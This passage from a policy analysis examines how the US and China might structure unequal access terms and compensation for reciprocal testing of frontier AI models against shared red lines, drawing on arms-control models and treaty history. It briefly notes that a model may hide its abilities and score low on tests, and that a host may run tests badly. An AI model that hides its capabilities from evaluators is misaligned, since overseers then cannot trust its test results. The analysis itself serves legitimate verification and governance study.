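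His argument seems to conflict with Corollary 2, under which a deal is possible however strong the temptation to cheat, as long as monitoring does no harm. The disagreement is about what the rival can offer. Coe and Vaynman's two states divide a fixed set of disputed goods, so one can always concede enough to match what the other would win by arming. A state that expected AI to make it permanently dominant might think its rival had nothing of equal value to give, or might not trust the rival to keep giving it.

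Daley presents this as a possibility, not as a finding about current AI. A measured lag of a few months doesn't look like a permanent lead, but a government acts on what it expects. If officials in Washington believed that a few more months would settle the competition, they could refuse tests even if that belief was wrong.

Better technology wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Daley argues that better monitoring can also mean better spying, because the same software serves both purposes. Suppose, for illustration, that six tests a year are enough to deter cheating and the owner can tolerate eight. Better analysis might reduce the number needed to four, but if it also lowered the number the owner could tolerate to three, an agreement would become impossible.

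Domestic politics can add to the difficulty. An owner that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can then use that doubt to demand stricter monitoring, which makes the owner more afraid of spying. The minimum openness required for an agreement is therefore partly a political choice about how much risk to accept.

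Daley's partial remedy is "filterability", which means designing the monitoring so that evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else. The owner must also be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. Daley says it is still conjecture whether this can work for frontier computing against a hostile state. The INF scanner is an encouraging precedent, but a capability test is harder to filter because testers who see only "pass" or "fail" can't tell a weak model from a badly run test.

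### How a capability test differs from an arms inspection

Corollary 2 assumes that enough cooperation can make cheating almost certain to be discovered. Inspectors who can visit any base at any time will eventually find a hidden missile. But even full access to an AI model may not expose cheating if the testers are poor at eliciting its capabilities or the owner has another model elsewhere. If the best available tests detect 50% of breaches and deterrence requires 60%, no deal is possible, even if testing reveals no secrets.

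The losses also differ from those in the model, where what A learns harms B only if A breaks the deal and starts a conflict or an arms race. A state that learns a useful training method from a test can improve its own AI models without crossing any red line, and the owner of the tested model would bear this loss for as long as the tests continued. Coe and Vaynman leave out such ongoing losses because inspections are cheap compared with arming, but they accept that large enough losses could prevent a deal.

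Coe and Vaynman also model arming as a waste that both states would gladly avoid. But a stronger AI model may write software or help with medical research as well as attack networks, so a state can lose more by giving it up than it gains from the agreement. Similarly, they note in another footnote that the interwar powers could have made mechanised armies easier to control by banning all motor vehicles, but this would have greatly harmed their civilian economies.

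Vaynman and Volpe study the overlap between military and civilian uses of 24 weapons technologies. They find that agreements are hardest to reach when the military and civilian versions look alike and the technology is used widely. Cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology all fall into this "dead zone". Military and civilian nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces.

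General-purpose AI models probably belong in the dead zone too. A red line on what a model can do avoids part of the problem, because testers don't have to work out whether the model's owner is a bank or an army. But banning a dangerous ability may still rule out models that are useful to civilians. Narrow red lines, such as one on the ability to attack computer networks unaided, would probably fit Coe and Vaynman's reasoning better than limits on general ability.

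In Coe and Vaynman's model, A never sees signs of cheating when B has complied. They say that a modest rate of such false alarms would not change their results much, but a higher rate would make deals harder to sustain. In capability tests, an AI model just below a red line could produce false alarms quite often.

The model also assumes short rounds in which an attempt to arm rarely succeeds, which gives A time to react. If a single training run can take an AI model across a red line between two annual tests, λ is high. With λ at 0.9, raising the chance of detection from 0 to 1 increases the term in square brackets in Proposition 2 only from 0.9 to 1, so monitoring adds little deterrence. Daley similarly argues that if monitors of computing power discover a forbidden run only after its owner has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. Testing would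 therefore have to take place during development, when the owner has the most to hide.

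## Unequal access terms

In Case A of the two-sided model, only unequal levels of openness suited both states. Negotiators seeking such a bargain would have to decide which parts of the access to make unequal and how to judge whether the result was fair.

### Identical and equivalent terms

Terms are identical if swapping the two countries' names in the agreement leaves every obligation the same, which anyone can check by reading the text. Equivalent terms fail this check because the two states grant different access for comparable assurance. Judging whether terms are equivalent requires estimates of testing skill, secrets and suspicion, and the two governments may disagree about all of these.

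Identical wording can give two states very unequal access. Suppose each state may test three of the other's models a year. If the first state's laboratories produce four large models a year and the second's produce 20, the quota covers 75% of the first state's models and 15% of the second's.

A rule giving foreign testers the same access as domestic regulators would be just as lopsided. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but only when a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, as Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. American testers could therefore examine how a Chinese chatbot was trained, but probably not how a model built for the army was. Chinese testers would get very little in return, because American developers' commitments to outside audits are voluntary.

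Identical limits can also set one state back more than the other. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a ban on any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. They acknowledge that this cap, though the same for everyone, would give up the American lead, and that verification might leak sensitive information. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They accept these drawbacks because they consider a race to superintelligence far more dangerous, and a government would have to agree with that judgement before it signed.

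The two governments can define reciprocity more easily in trade, where dollars provide a common unit for comparing concessions. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a "US$30 billion reciprocal tariff reduction", which The Straits Times describes as tariff cuts on that value of non-sensitive goods in each direction. AI access has no common unit, and the models that matter most for a red line are sensitive, whereas the goods in the trade deal are not.

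Even "comparable assurance" can mean either that both states' tests detect the same share of breaches or that both states' estimates of the chance of a breach fall below the same threshold. Suppose both states' tests detect 60% of breaches, and one state starts with a 30% estimate while the other starts with 10%. (The numbers here and in the examples below are illustrative.) By the Bayes calculation used earlier, a clean result lowers the first state's estimate to 14.6% and the second's to 4.3%. If both need an estimate below 5% before they rely on the agreement, the first must detect 88% of breaches and the second only 53%.

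A government could exploit the second definition by exaggerating its suspicion to get deeper access. Equal detection rates are harder to manipulate this way but may leave one government unconvinced. Negotiators would probably have to settle for a detection rate that each side privately considers good enough.

### What negotiators can make unequal

At least six terms can differ between the two states. The table shows what happens when negotiators ease each one for the leading state.

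| Term | Easier version for the leading state | Effect on its loss | Effect on the following state's compliance learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | Querying without safeguards instead of fine-tuning | Falls a lot, since foreign staff stay away from training systems | Falls most where further training would reveal more ability |
| Number of tests | Two a year instead of six | Falls, though one answer can still reveal a secret | Falls, but less if the same team would keep missing the same breach |
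| Age of the model | A model at least six months old | Falls to little once the delay matches the lead | Says nothing direct about the newest model |
| Subjects | Cyberattack only | Falls for every subject left out | None on the subjects left out |
| Detail of the result | Pass or fail instead of a score | Falls if the rival sees nothing else | Falls, because a faulty test may look like a pass |
| Who tests | The host under observation, or a third state | Falls if the rival never handles the model | Depends on the skill and honesty of whoever runs the test |

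The right depth of access may vary by subject. In OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, further training revealed much more ability in biology but hardly any more in cyberattack. On that evidence, a leading state could refuse to allow fine-tuning in cyber tests without greatly reducing its rival's assurance, but the same refusal in biology would make the test much weaker. This finding comes from one 2025 model, so the states would have to check it on newer models before basing a treaty on it.

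The states could also deepen access in steps, starting with queries and allowing fine-tuning only if the model scores close to the red line. This protects secrets when a model is far below the line. But a model that scores low because it hides its ability, or because the testers fail to draw that ability out, would not be fine-tuned. Choosing some low-scoring models at random for fine-tuning would reduce that risk.

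Extra tests can partly make up for weaker testing skill. If each test independently detects a share *d* of breaches, *n* tests detect 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ. A team that detects 30% of breaches per test would detect about 66% in three tests, slightly more than a team that detects 60% in one. The following state might therefore ask for three tests for each one it grants.

That calculation overstates the weaker team's chances, however, because a team that lacks a technique will probably miss the same breach every time. More tests can make up for bad luck and cover newly built models, but they do little to make up for a lack of skill. It also matters who chooses the models to be tested. If a state has 12 models and its rival picks three at random, each model has a 25% chance of being tested. If the state picks, it can leave out the one that breaks the rules.

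Limiting the subjects of testing protects the leading state from revealing abilities unrelated to the agreement. Each state could have a different list of subjects to test. China might care most about American cyberattack models, and the United States about Chinese biology models that anyone can download. But each state's list would show its rival what it fears, and a state would learn nothing about a red line it had agreed not to test.

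### The cost of delay

Letting a model age before a rival tests it is an attractive way to protect a lead. If the leading state is *L* months ahead and opens a model that is *A* months old, the rival sees technology about *L* − *A* months ahead of its own. Once *A* reaches *L*, the rival sees nothing more advanced than what it already has.

In the following example, the leading state is six months ahead, the red line is a score of 60, and the leading state's newest model could score 66. That state's best score has been rising by two points a month, and the testers recover a model's full ability.

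| Age of the tested model | Its score | Result | How far it is ahead of the rival's technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 66 | Breach found | 6 months |
| 2 months | 62 | Breach found | 4 months |
| 4 months | 58 | Pass | 2 months |
| 6 months | 54 | Pass | None |

The six-month delay protects the leading state's technology almost completely, but the model that passes the test is no longer the state's best. A less skilful team that recovers 95% of a model's ability would record 58.9 for the two-month-old model and miss that breach too.

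If tests take place every six months and cover only models at least six months old, testers find a breach six to twelve months after the owner finishes the model. By then, a following state that was six months behind may have crossed the red line itself, and the finding would come too late to warn it.

Testers could try to correct for the delay. If scores rise by two points a month, they might treat any score above 48 on a six-month-old model as a sign that the newest one exceeds 60. This works only while progress is steady, and such a correction would not have accounted for Moonshot's jump on its own cyber test between July and October 2026.

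A better compromise is to allow shallow tests, such as querying, on the newest model and deep tests, such as fine-tuning, on an older one. If the older model scores 40 when queried and 52 after fine-tuning, testers have some reason to add a similar margin to the new model's score from querying. The margin may not carry over between models, but it is more informative than having no comparison.

The agreement would also have to count the delay from the end of training. A company can hold a finished model for months before releasing it, so a promise to give access six months after release could mean a wait of nearly a year.

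### Scores, verdicts and testers

Reporting only pass or fail reveals less than reporting a score, as long as the limit stays fixed. If the rival could move the limit, it could work out the score. Seven yes-or-no answers are enough to find a whole number from 1 to 100, because each answer can halve the remaining range. The states should therefore fix the limit in advance and count any change to it as a new test.

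Testers who receive only a verdict, however, lack the kind of records that OpenAI staff used to find the fault behind their model's low puzzle scores. The host could add a short technical report showing how many attempts ended in software errors, whether the software cut off any of the model's history, and whether the model had first matched its owner's published scores. That would expose some failures without handing over the answers.

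The host can run the test itself, using engineers who know the model well and keeping foreign staff away from it, while the trailing state chooses the tasks and watches. An honest host could partly make up for its rival's weaker testing skill, but the host has a reason to do a poor job. CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing Z.ai's published scores, and observers could demand the same check from the host. This would catch a host that disabled useful tools for every task, but not one that held back a special method for the treaty's tasks.

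A third state testing the models would need both skill and the trust of the two rivals. Britain has the skill, but its AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 jointly with its American counterpart, so Beijing would have good reason to doubt its neutrality. The third state would also learn from the models it tested, and each model's owner would have to trust it not to pass that knowledge on.

A shared computing facility might replace the third state. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a data centre that both countries have checked and that runs computations without disclosing the private material they use. One country, the "Prover", tries to show that it is complying, and the other, the "Verifier", examines the evidence. In reciprocal testing, each country would take both roles. The facility could in principle run the Verifier's secret tasks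 on the Prover's secret model and release only the agreed result.

Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but that a few years of serious effort would probably make it possible. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. A perfect facility could keep the tasks and weights private, but it would not make an unskilled team better at eliciting what the model can do.

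### Unequal terms in earlier treaties

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The United States, which had several times as many warheads, feared secret underground tests because seismologists could not always distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union feared spying. Both numbers reflected political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and as Daley points out, neither came from a technical expert.

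The quota would have been the same for both countries. Unequal quotas would not have helped, because Washington would have learned nothing about Soviet tests from extra Soviet visits to American sites. If Moscow could really accept no more than three inspections and Washington needed at least seven, the negotiators faced something like Case B. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. The treaty they signed that August did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections, and both countries went on testing underground for decades.

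The dispute fits poorly with the argument for refusal, because the leading state wanted more access and the trailing state wanted less. A likely reason is that the Soviet Union was much more secretive, so inspectors would have learned more there than in the United States. In AI, the trailing state publishes more of its models' weights, while the leading state keeps its best models closed. The United States may therefore fear inspectors more than its rival does this time.

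The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the limits themselves unequal. Britain and the United States, which were ahead, could each have 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, while Japan could have 315,000. All three feared an expensive building race, and Japan also feared that the United States would win it. In return for accepting the lower limit, Japan got a freeze on fortifications at several Pacific bases, including American ones in Guam and the Philippines. The treaty needed no inspectors because such large ships were hard to hide.

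Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage and received 60%. Many of its naval officers considered the ratio humiliating and dangerous, and the dispute grew after a further naval treaty in 1930. In November of that year, an ultranationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, whose government had accepted the newer terms, and Hamaguchi later died. After more than a decade under the ratio, Japan renounced the Washington treaty in December 1934, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

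A similar AI agreement would let the leading state have stronger models than its rival. Unequal access under a common red line is a milder demand, because both states accept the same limit. The Japanese case still shows the risk of writing a country's rank into a treaty as a number.

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to photograph military forces. The United States was ahead in satellites, and many European members had none. Moscow had long feared that such flights would be used for spying, and had rejected President Eisenhower's original proposal for them in 1955.

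Its quotas roughly followed the size of the country. The United States had to accept up to 42 flights a year, as did Russia and Belarus together, while Britain, France and Germany each had to accept 12 and Portugal two. Camera resolution was limited to about 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck. All sensors had to be commercially available to every member, so a technically advanced state could not bring better ones. The observed country could also insist on supplying the aircraft, with the visitors aboard to watch how the crew used it.

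Members flew more than 1,500 missions after the treaty took effect in 2002. The United States left in November 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Russia left in December 2021, after failing to get guarantees that the remaining members would not pass its data to Washington. The treaty continued without the two rivals, but the dispute over data suggests that rivals may also distrust third states as testers.

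The treaty's sensor limits would also work badly for AI. A 30-centimetre image is good enough for counting tanks, even if a secret camera could take a much sharper one. A rule limiting both teams to tools available to everyone would protect elicitation methods and reduce the gap between the teams. But GPT-6 Astra's low scores on neutral software suggest that the rule could also let both states' violations go undetected.

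The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has the most unequal access terms of the four. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and allows them to keep their weapons. Every other member must accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency on all its peaceful nuclear material, an obligation the five do not have. States without weapons, notably West Germany and Japan, feared that inspectors would expose commercial secrets while their competitors were exempt.

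President Lyndon Johnson tried to answer that complaint in December 1967 by offering to open American nuclear facilities to inspection, except those with direct national security significance. All five nuclear-weapon states eventually signed voluntary agreements under which they list civilian facilities and the agency inspects only some of them. These gestures, along with promises of technical cooperation and disarmament, helped make the terms acceptable.

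The terms have lasted since 1970, and the members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. India refused to join a treaty it considered discriminatory, however, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Inspectors on the voluntary inspections never had to verify that the five had no weapons, since the treaty allowed them to have some. But if two states accept the same red line on AI, the following state will need evidence that the leading state obeys it, and testing a few harmless models that the leading state volunteers would provide almost none.

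### A sample schedule

The illustrative schedule below covers a case where the leading state is about six months ahead and has the better testing team, and both states accept the same red lines on cyberattack and biology. Negotiators would have to replace its numbers with their own estimates.

| Term | Leading state's models | Following state's models |
|---|---|---|
| Newest models, before release | Querying without safeguards; the host runs the rival's tasks while the rival watches | Fine-tuning on the owner's machines; the rival's team runs the tests |
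| Tests of new models | Four a year; the rival chooses the models | Two a year; the rival chooses the models |
| Older models | Fine-tuning of two models a year, at least six months after training ends | No quota for models with public weights, which the rival can download |
| Result | New models: "pass", "close" or "fail", with a report of technical faults; older models: full scores | Full scores |
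| Elicitation | The host must use the best methods from its own products and first reproduce its published scores | The owner must supply the prompts and settings it recommends |
| Records | Testers delete the model's answers on an agreed date, and the owner may check | The same |
| Unclear results | A "close" result leads to one deeper test within 14 days | A score within five points of the limit leads to a repeat test within 14 days |

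The record-keeping rule applies Daley's idea of filterability. Deletion offers limited protection here, because a visiting engineer can remember a useful idea. Daley also recommends a rapid procedure for challenges and a graduated response to violations, such as adding inspections or suspending market access.

Suppose the following state's observers detect half of all breaches in new models, and the later tests detect half of the rest. The state would eventually find 75% of breaches, but a third of those discoveries would come at least six months late. If the leading state's better team finds 75% promptly, its evidence is more valuable even though the totals match. If only prompt detection deters cheating, the following state's useful detection rate is 50%. It could then reasonably ask for fine-tuning access to one new model a year, or offer less access to its own models.

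The terms should change when the lead does. A review clause might read as follows:

1. Every six months, the two states compare their best models on tests they have agreed in advance, separately for cyberattack and biology.
2. If the lead in a subject is below two months at two reviews in a row, both states follow the right-hand column for that subject.
3. If the other state leads by more than two months at two reviews in a row, the columns change places.
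4. Either state may call an early review after a sudden advance.
5. If the states disagree, the current terms continue for 90 days, after which either may suspend tests of unreleased models.

Two states at the same level would have less to learn from each other's technology, so the second rule gives both the deeper tests. Requiring two reviews in a row keeps one exceptional model from changing the schedule. The states would also have to agree on how to convert scores into months. Epoch's lenient and strict rules gave estimates of the open-weight lag that differed by two months, which is as large as the threshold in this clause.

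The clause could fail when the lead changes hands, because the state that had just fallen behind would have to open its newest models more widely and might prefer to leave. Both states might still accept the clause at the start, Washington because it expected to stay ahead and Beijing because it expected to take the lead soon. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up.

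### Status, domestic politics and the question of who leads

Both governments spoke of reciprocity throughout 2026. After the Beijing summit in May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described a relationship "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". Hindustan Times' *Respect, fairness, reciprocity* reported that both governments' accounts of the September visit used the phrase "respect, fairness and reciprocity". Neither government applied the word to testing in these statements.

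Foreign Minister Wang Yi gave the fullest public definition of reciprocity. He said it means that neither side stands above the other, that each side's concerns receive equal treatment and that cooperation develops in a balanced way, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). A schedule that gave American models lighter tests because they were stronger would fit badly with his first point. But his other points leave room for equivalent terms, since treating different concerns equally may require different access.

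The Chinese wording leans towards parity. 凤凰网's news report *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026) quotes Ambassador Xie Feng using *duideng*, which can mean both "reciprocal" and "on an equal footing". The report uses the same word for the tariff cuts, in which both sides make concessions of equal dollar value. Xi has also warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He was speaking about developing countries, but a Chinese negotiator could easily use the phrase to object to unequal inspections.

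Negotiators could make unequal terms less insulting by describing situations rather than naming countries. For example, any state whose best model was at least ten points ahead could choose a host-run test instead of fine-tuning. The rule would pass the name-swapping check, although everyone would know which state it helped. Unlike the NPT's fixed 1967 cutoff, it would also let a state's status change.

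Equivalent terms are harder to defend at home than identical ones. A president can justify identical terms by saying that the other country opened everything his own did. To defend the sample schedule, he would have to explain why four shallow tests were worth two deep ones, using estimates that depend partly on secret information. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen in November he rejected "anything to control or stifle SI", though he spoke of joint guardrails the next day.

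Opponents could attack every difference between the columns. Daley describes how critics of a complete nuclear test ban argued that a country might muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but the critics chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and treated any remaining doubt as a reason to reject the ban. An American critic could argue the same way about a hidden Chinese model, and a Chinese critic about an American host that ran the tests badly. Daley suggests that specialists test such scenarios in advance, repeat one another's work independently and publish the range of uncertainty. He expects this to make the disputes more manageable, but not to end them.

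The schedule also requires the states to agree on who leads. Washington already claims the lead in public, so it may be harder to get Beijing to sign a document that confirms it. The lead may also differ between cyberattack and biology, and either state may have a stronger model that it has not shown. Since the leading state gets lighter tests of its newest models, a state could benefit from exaggerating its strength. But it would need high scores to support the claim, and those scores might reveal a breach.

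The states could avoid the question by letting each choose either column for its own models. The written terms would then be identical, and a state with more technology to protect would probably choose the lighter tests of new models, even though it would have to accept more of them. But the state with weaker models might choose the same column to hide its weakness. The United States would then lose the deep access to unreleased Chinese models that made the bargain worthwhile. This arrangement works only if each government would accept either column from its rival, and the United States might not accept the lighter one from China.

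## Compensation for the state that gives up more

If two states can't agree on identical terms, one could compensate the other instead of changing the terms. Who should pay depends on what the terms are. If both states open their models equally, the leading state exposes more and would want payment. If the leading state gets lighter tests, as in the sample schedule, it has already protected many of its secrets, and the following state could ask for payment because it gives up assurance. A leading state that demanded both lighter tests and full payment for exposure would be asking to be compensated twice for the same loss.

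In the illustrative figures from the argument for refusal, the leading state valued what it learned under identical terms at 10 and refused because exposure would harm it by 12. The following state gained 14 and lost 2, so it came out 12 ahead. The leading state would therefore sign for any payment it valued at more than 2, and the following state would still benefit after making any payment it valued at less than 12. If lighter tests cut the leading state's harm to 7 and the following state's gain to 1, the leading state would be 3 ahead and the following state 1 behind, so the leading state would pay instead. In practice, neither government would know the other's figures, and both would have reason to exaggerate their losses.

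### What the bargaining model implies

The formal model of arms control already includes compensation. The monitoring state rewards the other's compliance with a better settlement of their disputes, and the most it can offer is *S*, the amount the deal saves. As Coe and Vaynman explain, a state that offered more would do better by letting the deal collapse, so its rival could not trust the offer. In the model, each state gains in full whatever the other concedes. An extra payment of the same kind changes nothing, because the monitoring state could already have offered it.

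A payment helps only if the receiver values it more than it costs the giver. Suppose each round's payment is worth *v* to the receiver and costs the giver *c*, and payments stop for good once either state breaks the deal. The deal then saves a further (*v* − *c*) ÷ (1 − δ), which adds to *S* in Propositions 2 and 3. This is an extension of the model, not a result from it. In the earlier numerical example, δ was 0.9 and the monitoring state needed at least a 21% chance of noticing an attempt to cheat. The table shows how different payments to the monitored state would change that figure.

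| Worth to the receiver, per round | Cost to the giver, per round | *S* | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | No payment | 1.0 | 21% |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 1.2 | 16% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 21% |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.8 | 29% |

The payment in the second row also makes openness safer, because the deal now holds until the monitoring state could get about 6.9 from conflict with an exposed rival, up from 6.7. Such a payment lowers the minimum openness and raises the maximum, so a large enough one could make a deal possible in situations like Case B, where no level of access worked for the leading state.

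Payments discourage cheating only while some are still to come, because the receiver keeps what it has already been paid whether or not it complies. The giver must also be willing to stop paying after a breach. If it would continue because the payments serve its own interests, they give its rival no reason to comply.

Paying the following state to accept shallow tests may persuade it to sign, but it does not help its testers find a breach. It also leaves the leading state with less to lose if the deal ends, and so more tempted to cheat. Paying the leading state for its exposure gives it more to lose, which makes cheating less tempting, provided that the payments stop after a breach.

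### Possible payments

| Payment | Likely giver | Can the giver pay in stages and stop after a breach? | Does it add to the giver's loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Leading state | It can stop deliveries, but chips already delivered keep working | Yes, if a shortage of computing power is holding the rival back |
| Rented computing power | Leading state | Yes, almost at once | Yes, and the rival keeps any model it has trained |
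| Use of models | Leading state | Yes, by closing accounts | Yes, through distillation |
| Safety techniques | Either | It can teach in stages but can't take knowledge back | Sometimes, because some techniques also improve performance |
| Help with elicitation | The better tester | The same | Yes, because the rival can use the methods on its own models |
| Incident warnings | Either | Yes, but stopping may harm both states | Little, if the warnings leave out technical detail |
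| Openness about data centres | Following state | It can close the sites but can't erase what visitors saw | Yes, because visitors learn how much computing power it has |
| Concessions outside AI | Either | Yes, for tariffs and regular purchases | Not directly |

Chips are the most obvious thing for the leading state to offer, but they may also reduce its lead the most. In the earlier illustration, a six-month wait for computing power held the following state back, so leaked software did not shorten the leading state's lead. Chips that cut the wait to four months would shorten it by two months. A leading state that offered chips in return for lighter tests could easily lose more of its lead than the lighter tests preserved.

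Access to models is easier to withdraw. Washington could allow Chinese hospitals to use American models and close their accounts after a breach of the agreement. But Chinese companies already reach these models through resellers, so the offer may not be worth much to Beijing. Every new account would also give distillers another possible source of answers to train their own models on.

Some safety techniques raise a similar problem. Bucknall and colleagues mention reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and improves both its safety and its performance. They think a state could share methods that keep an AI system from copying or improving itself without human approval, as long as the methods reveal nothing sensitive. A leading state would benefit if its rival used such methods, so it could gain more than it lost by sharing them. It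 might therefore share them without any deal, and they would then be useless as a reward.

Warnings about incidents carry less risk of spreading technology. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) calls incident reporting and risk-management protocols safer than technical cooperation. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel in September 2026, so neither can easily demand something in return for it now. Faster or more detailed warnings would be a new concession.

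The best compensation that the state with weaker models can offer within AI may be openness about its data centres. A team that knows how many chips a site has can estimate the most training that could be done there, which would ease American suspicions about secret models. China might object to this as much as to a model test, since it would show Washington how well US chip controls were working. Beijing could instead promise to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. This would directly reduce the American loss, and US companies could check whether suspicious traffic fell. But the Chinese government calls accusations of distillation groundless, so it would find such a promise awkward.

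Concessions outside AI fit the model best because they don't change the lead in AI, a state can make them month by month, and the two sides may value them very differently. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump said he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers". George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told the newspaper that progress was easier to make on farm trade than on AI or chip controls, and that a farm deal could help Trump at home after his party's midterm losses. Chinese buyers who need soybeans anyway would give up little by buying American ones, while Trump might value the purchases highly.

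The risk is that a quarrel over trade would also stop the tests. The current US-China trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

### How the United States shared nuclear locks

Permissive action links are locks that prevent anyone without the right code from detonating a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for them with the Soviet Union and asked for nothing in return, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed Americans. John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, also described the idea in a public speech in Michigan in December 1962. The Soviet Union later fitted locks of its own, though it is unclear how much the American information contributed.

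Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines this case in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) and emphasizes how complex a safety technology is. An early PAL was much like an ordinary combination lock, so an American could explain the principle without revealing how the warhead worked. Later versions sat deep inside the weapon, so a useful explanation might have exposed the design around them. Engineers sharing a complex device also have to work with the other side's engineers, who need to trust them, because a speech or a diagram isn't enough. Each meeting could reveal something else. When Chinese specialists sought help with PALs in the 1990s, the United States declined.

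Unequal states can form the working relationships that such help requires. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that after the political opening of the early 1970s, China was a latecomer in nuclear science, power and safety and "eager to learn", while the United States led in all three and was eager to resume work with Chinese scientists. RAND concludes from the PAL case that earlier contact between specialists can make later cooperation possible.

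Ding's distinction between simple and complex technology partly applies to elicitation. The two settings that tripled OpenAI's score on puzzle games are simple, and an engineer could explain them in a few minutes. Retraining a model to find its worst-case abilities is complex and would probably require long visits and shared infrastructure. By Ding's reasoning, the leading state could share the settings much more safely than the retraining.

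But a simple elicitation method is riskier to share than a simple lock. A PAL restricts what its owner can do with a weapon, whereas a better way to run a model makes the model more useful. OpenAI's settings also reduced the amount of output the model needed, which any company would welcome. Teaching a rival to test therefore also teaches it to use its own models better, and simple methods spread fastest.

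An owner could avoid most of this problem by giving foreign testers only the prompts, settings and software suited to the model under test, and keeping its general methods to itself. The mathematics prompt that Z.ai recommends for GLM-5.2, for example, suits that model and may do little for anyone else's. The testers would get better results but gain less that they could reuse.

### Paying for disarmament

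After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States helped pay to dismantle weapons in former Soviet states. Congress created the programme in 1991, at the urging of Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and initially allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million. A country could receive help only if the president certified that it was committed to several conditions, including paying a substantial share of the costs, allowing US verification and not reusing the nuclear material from destroyed weapons in new ones. Washington mostly supplied equipment and services through American contractors, which made the aid harder to divert than cash.

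The programme helped persuade Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus to send all their Soviet nuclear warheads to Russia by the end of 1996, although security promises and other aid also influenced them. Over two decades it helped to deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy hundreds of missiles.

Washington could also stop paying. In 2002 the Bush administration would not certify that Russia was committed to complying with its arms control agreements, and new projects stopped for months until Congress approved a waiver. But the United States couldn't recover what it had already spent. It spent roughly $100 million on a Russian plant for disposing of liquid missile fuel, then learned that Russia had used the fuel for space launches and the plant had nothing to process. Russia ended most of the cooperation in 2014.

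Nunn-Lugar is a weaker precedent for AI than its results suggest. Russia needed money badly in the 1990s, whereas China can pay for its own testing laboratories. Washington could also pay for each missile destroyed, because an inspector could watch a crew cut it up and it stayed destroyed. But a test that finds no problems in a model is out of date as soon as the owner trains another. The programme's use of in-kind payment transfers better, since a state could supply secure test equipment instead of chips that its rival could use for anything.

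Under Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members promise "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses of nuclear energy. States that gave up the right to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections could expect help with power, medicine and research in return. Many received it, though developing countries have long complained that suppliers hold too much back.

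The suppliers attached conditions. According to New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy*, US law requires nuclear cooperation agreements to bind partners to peaceful use, international safeguards and physical protection of nuclear material. Partners also need American consent before they enrich, reprocess or pass on what they receive. A chip agreement could copy several of these terms, for instance by banning military use and resale.

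Peaceful nuclear cooperation can contribute to the spread of weapons it is meant to prevent, as it did in India. Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 nuclear explosion. It had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it had promised peaceful use. Canada then cut off nuclear cooperation, but India still had the reactor, the plutonium and the trained staff.

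Help can also strengthen a commercial rival without any breach. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* attributes much of the success of China's nuclear industry to the systematic acquisition of foreign technology. The paper openly takes a competitive view of China, but an American official considering whether to offer chips as compensation would probably share its concern.

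A nuclear supplier can withhold the next load of fuel. Rented computing power is a closer equivalent than chips, because the supplier can cut off access to it, while chips need no further supplies once delivered.

### What Washington would trade

The United States uses export controls as a bargaining chip. Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in October 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department office that administers the controls, then suspended for one year a rule extending them to affiliates of certain listed companies. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless the bureau extended it. This is a sensible design for compensation, because the giver can end it by doing nothing.

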